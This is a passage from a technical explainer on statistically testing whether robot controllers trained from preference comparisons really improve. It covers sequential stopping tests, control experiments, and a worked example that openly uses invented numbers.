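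With success scored as 1, failure as 0 and ξ held at 0.5, each fixed pair multiplies X by 1.5 and each broken pair halves it. Eight fixed pairs with none broken bring X to 25.6 and end the test. With one early broken pair, the test needs ten fixed pairs to end.

Snyder and colleagues applied both tests to recorded evaluations of robot policies on ten tasks:

| | Fixed-size test | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, partial progress |
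|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 runs | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five hardware tasks | 500 runs | 376 | 286 |

Scoring partial progress reduced the number of simulated runs needed by 70 percent and the number of hardware runs by 43 percent. When only success was scored, STEP needed fewer trials than N-SCORE. A controller that makes more progress on average can still succeed less often. An arm that always brings the block nine tenths of the way to the target never succeeds, but it makes more progress on average than an arm that reaches the target half the time and otherwise misses the block.

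Stopping a test when one controller is ahead tends to overstate its lead. A team that needs to know the size of the improvement as well as its direction should run more trials afterwards.

### Checks before and alongside the test

A closed-loop test shows whether a controller improved, but not why. Several controls narrow down the reason:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the luck share by repeating runs under the same conditions | Close to 1 | Verdicts from separate episodes contain little information about actions |
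| Report accuracy separately for pairs from different episodes and pairs from the same state | High for different episodes, near 50% for the same state | The model recognises easy episodes |
| Fit a second model that sees only the starting conditions | It predicts nearly as well as the full model | The full model's accuracy comes mostly from the start |
| Train a controller on shuffled verdicts | It improves as much as with real ones | The gain comes from some other part of the training |
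| Train a controller on successful rollouts alone | It improves as much as with comparisons | Imitation is enough |
| Run the old controller again | The new controller's lead is no larger than the difference between the two old runs | The lead may be noise |

The first three checks need no new controller. A model with low same-state accuracy can still be useful, as was the text-game critic that was right only 57 percent of the time. The team should also report accuracy for pairs with a large difference in outcome, since those pairs matter most for control.

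For the shuffled-label control, the team randomly swaps winners and losers and keeps everything else the same, including the rollouts and the number of updates. A controller can still really improve under shuffled labels, for example through extra training on good data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar check, which trains policies with zero, random and reversed rewards. If a policy does well with these rewards, researchers cannot use the data set to test whether a method learned the right reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that most existing benchmarks for learning from recordings were unsuitable for studying reward learning.

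Ko and colleagues used a control trained only on successful rollouts, which tests whether the comparisons add anything to good examples. A gain may have an even simpler explanation. In the hammering task, Sheng and colleagues replaced the learned corrector with a script that moved the arm back to an earlier position after a fixed time. The script gained 15.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the corrector. Reveron-Fonseca studied a network with memory that beat one without by 25 points. The difference shrank to 3.3 points when a memoryless network of the same size received the current time step as an input, so most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from information about how much time was left.

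Finding no significant difference does not show that two controllers are equally good. To call them equivalent, Sheng and colleagues required the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates to lie within 5 percentage points of zero. The script and the corrector did not consistently meet this standard. With 400 pairs, 30 percent of them discordant, the interval extends 4.5 points either way, so two controllers would pass only if their measured success rates were within half a point of each other.

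### A complete example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to improve a robot arm that succeeds at a pushing task about half the time. The team has a simulator that can restore states, and it trains a preference model on pairs of rollouts from separate episodes.

Repeated runs give a luck share of 0.7. The model ranks 81 percent of held-out pairs from different episodes correctly, but a model that sees only the first image ranks 79 percent correctly. On 400 same-state pairs, the full model scores 52 percent, plus or minus 5 points. The team concludes that the model has mostly learned to recognise easy starts, so they do not train a controller on it.

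It then collects new comparisons between continuations that start from the same restored state and have the same later random events. A model fitted to these comparisons correctly ranks 66 percent of held-out same-state pairs.

Before running any test, the team writes down 400 new simulator seeds, the number of runs, and its main question, which is whether the controller trained on the new comparisons beats the old one. It also trains the two control versions. The fixed and broken pairs below are relative to the old controller's first run:

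| Controller | Successes in 400 | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, first run | 200 | | |
| Old, second run | 204 | 56 | 52 |
| Shuffled verdicts | 197 | 55 | 58 |
| Successful rollouts only | 228 | 76 | 48 |
| Real verdicts | 244 | 86 | 42 |

The two runs of the old controller differ on 27 percent of the starts but have nearly the same total. The controller trained on real verdicts gains 11 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 16 and a p-value of about 0.0001. Shuffling the verdicts eliminates the gain, so the gain depends on their content.

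The comparison with imitation is less clear. The controller trained on real verdicts succeeds in 66 pairs where the imitating controller fails, and fails in 50 where the imitating controller succeeds, for a net gain of 16 successes (p = 0.16). If the true difference is 4 percentage points, detecting it would take about 1,400 pairs. The team can say that its method improved the controller, but not that learning from comparisons worked better than copying successes. It also trained each version only once, so it cannot yet say that the method would work as well if training were repeated.

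The team then moves to the physical arm and decides in advance to test at most 300 starting positions. It uses the gambler's rule with a fixed stake of 0.34, the value that would have made X grow fastest on the simulated results (a lead of 44 divided by 128 discordant pairs). At each position, it runs both controllers in random order. After 140 positions, there are 29 fixed pairs and 13 broken ones, and

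X = 1.34²⁹ × 0.66¹³ ≈ 22

The test stops with the conclusion that the new controller is better. If X had stayed below 20 for all 300 positions, the result would have been inconclusive, which is not evidence that the training had failed.

If the simulated test had shown no gain despite the good same-state accuracy, the problem would more likely have arisen later in the process, from unclear credit for single actions, exploitation of the reward model's errors, or candidates that the model could not rank. The natural next check would have been to label the new controller's own rollouts.

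### What offline measures can still do

Closed-loop tests take a lot of work. Gläßer and colleagues report that one experimenter took three days to run about 150 trials with one of their robots. At that pace, 385 trials for each of two controllers would take about 15 days. Offline scores avoid this delay and the danger of running a poor controller. A team can use them to find broken models, diagnose the kinds of failure listed in the table of checks, and decide which controllers to test first.

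Scores from a simulator or world model can also guide a test without deciding its result. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several robot policies by running more trials where the order is still uncertain. The scores may influence which policies the robot runs next, but only real trials count as evidence, so misleading scores cannot raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the chosen limit. In a towel-folding test, scores from a world model that predicted real performance well (a correlation of 0.89) reduced the number of trials only from 204 to 195. Most of the method's savings came from how it divides the permitted error among the comparisons.

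A trial can be more informative if it is scored on more than success or failure. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compares two systems by how soon each reaches successive levels of progress, even when both succeed or both fail. The scoring is "offline" in that it happens after the systems have run in closed loop, so the method does not predict how an untested controller will perform.

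One measure credits each stretch of progress to the run that completed it first, weighted by the length of the stretch. Suppose run A jumps from no progress to 60 percent at step 10, while run B reaches 40 percent at step 8 and gets no further. Run B is credited with the first 40 points and run A with the next 20, so this measure ranks run B higher. Another measure compares the runs at the highest level of progress that they did not reach at the same time. That level is 60 percent, which only run A reached, so this measure ranks run A higher. A team therefore has to decide beforehand whether it cares more about speed or about getting further.

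In tests on software agents and simple simulated environments, comparing success alone produced ties on about 75 percent of task instances, while the new measures reduced this to about 35 percent. The first measure in the example detected a significant difference in 78 percent of the pairs of systems, compared with 58 percent for success rate. Neither measure detected a significant difference when both sets of runs came from the same system.

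Diaz notes that the measures work only if intermediate progress is meaningful and finishing sooner is better. They also assume that progress never falls, so an arm that brings the block close to the target and then knocks it off the table keeps full credit for coming close.
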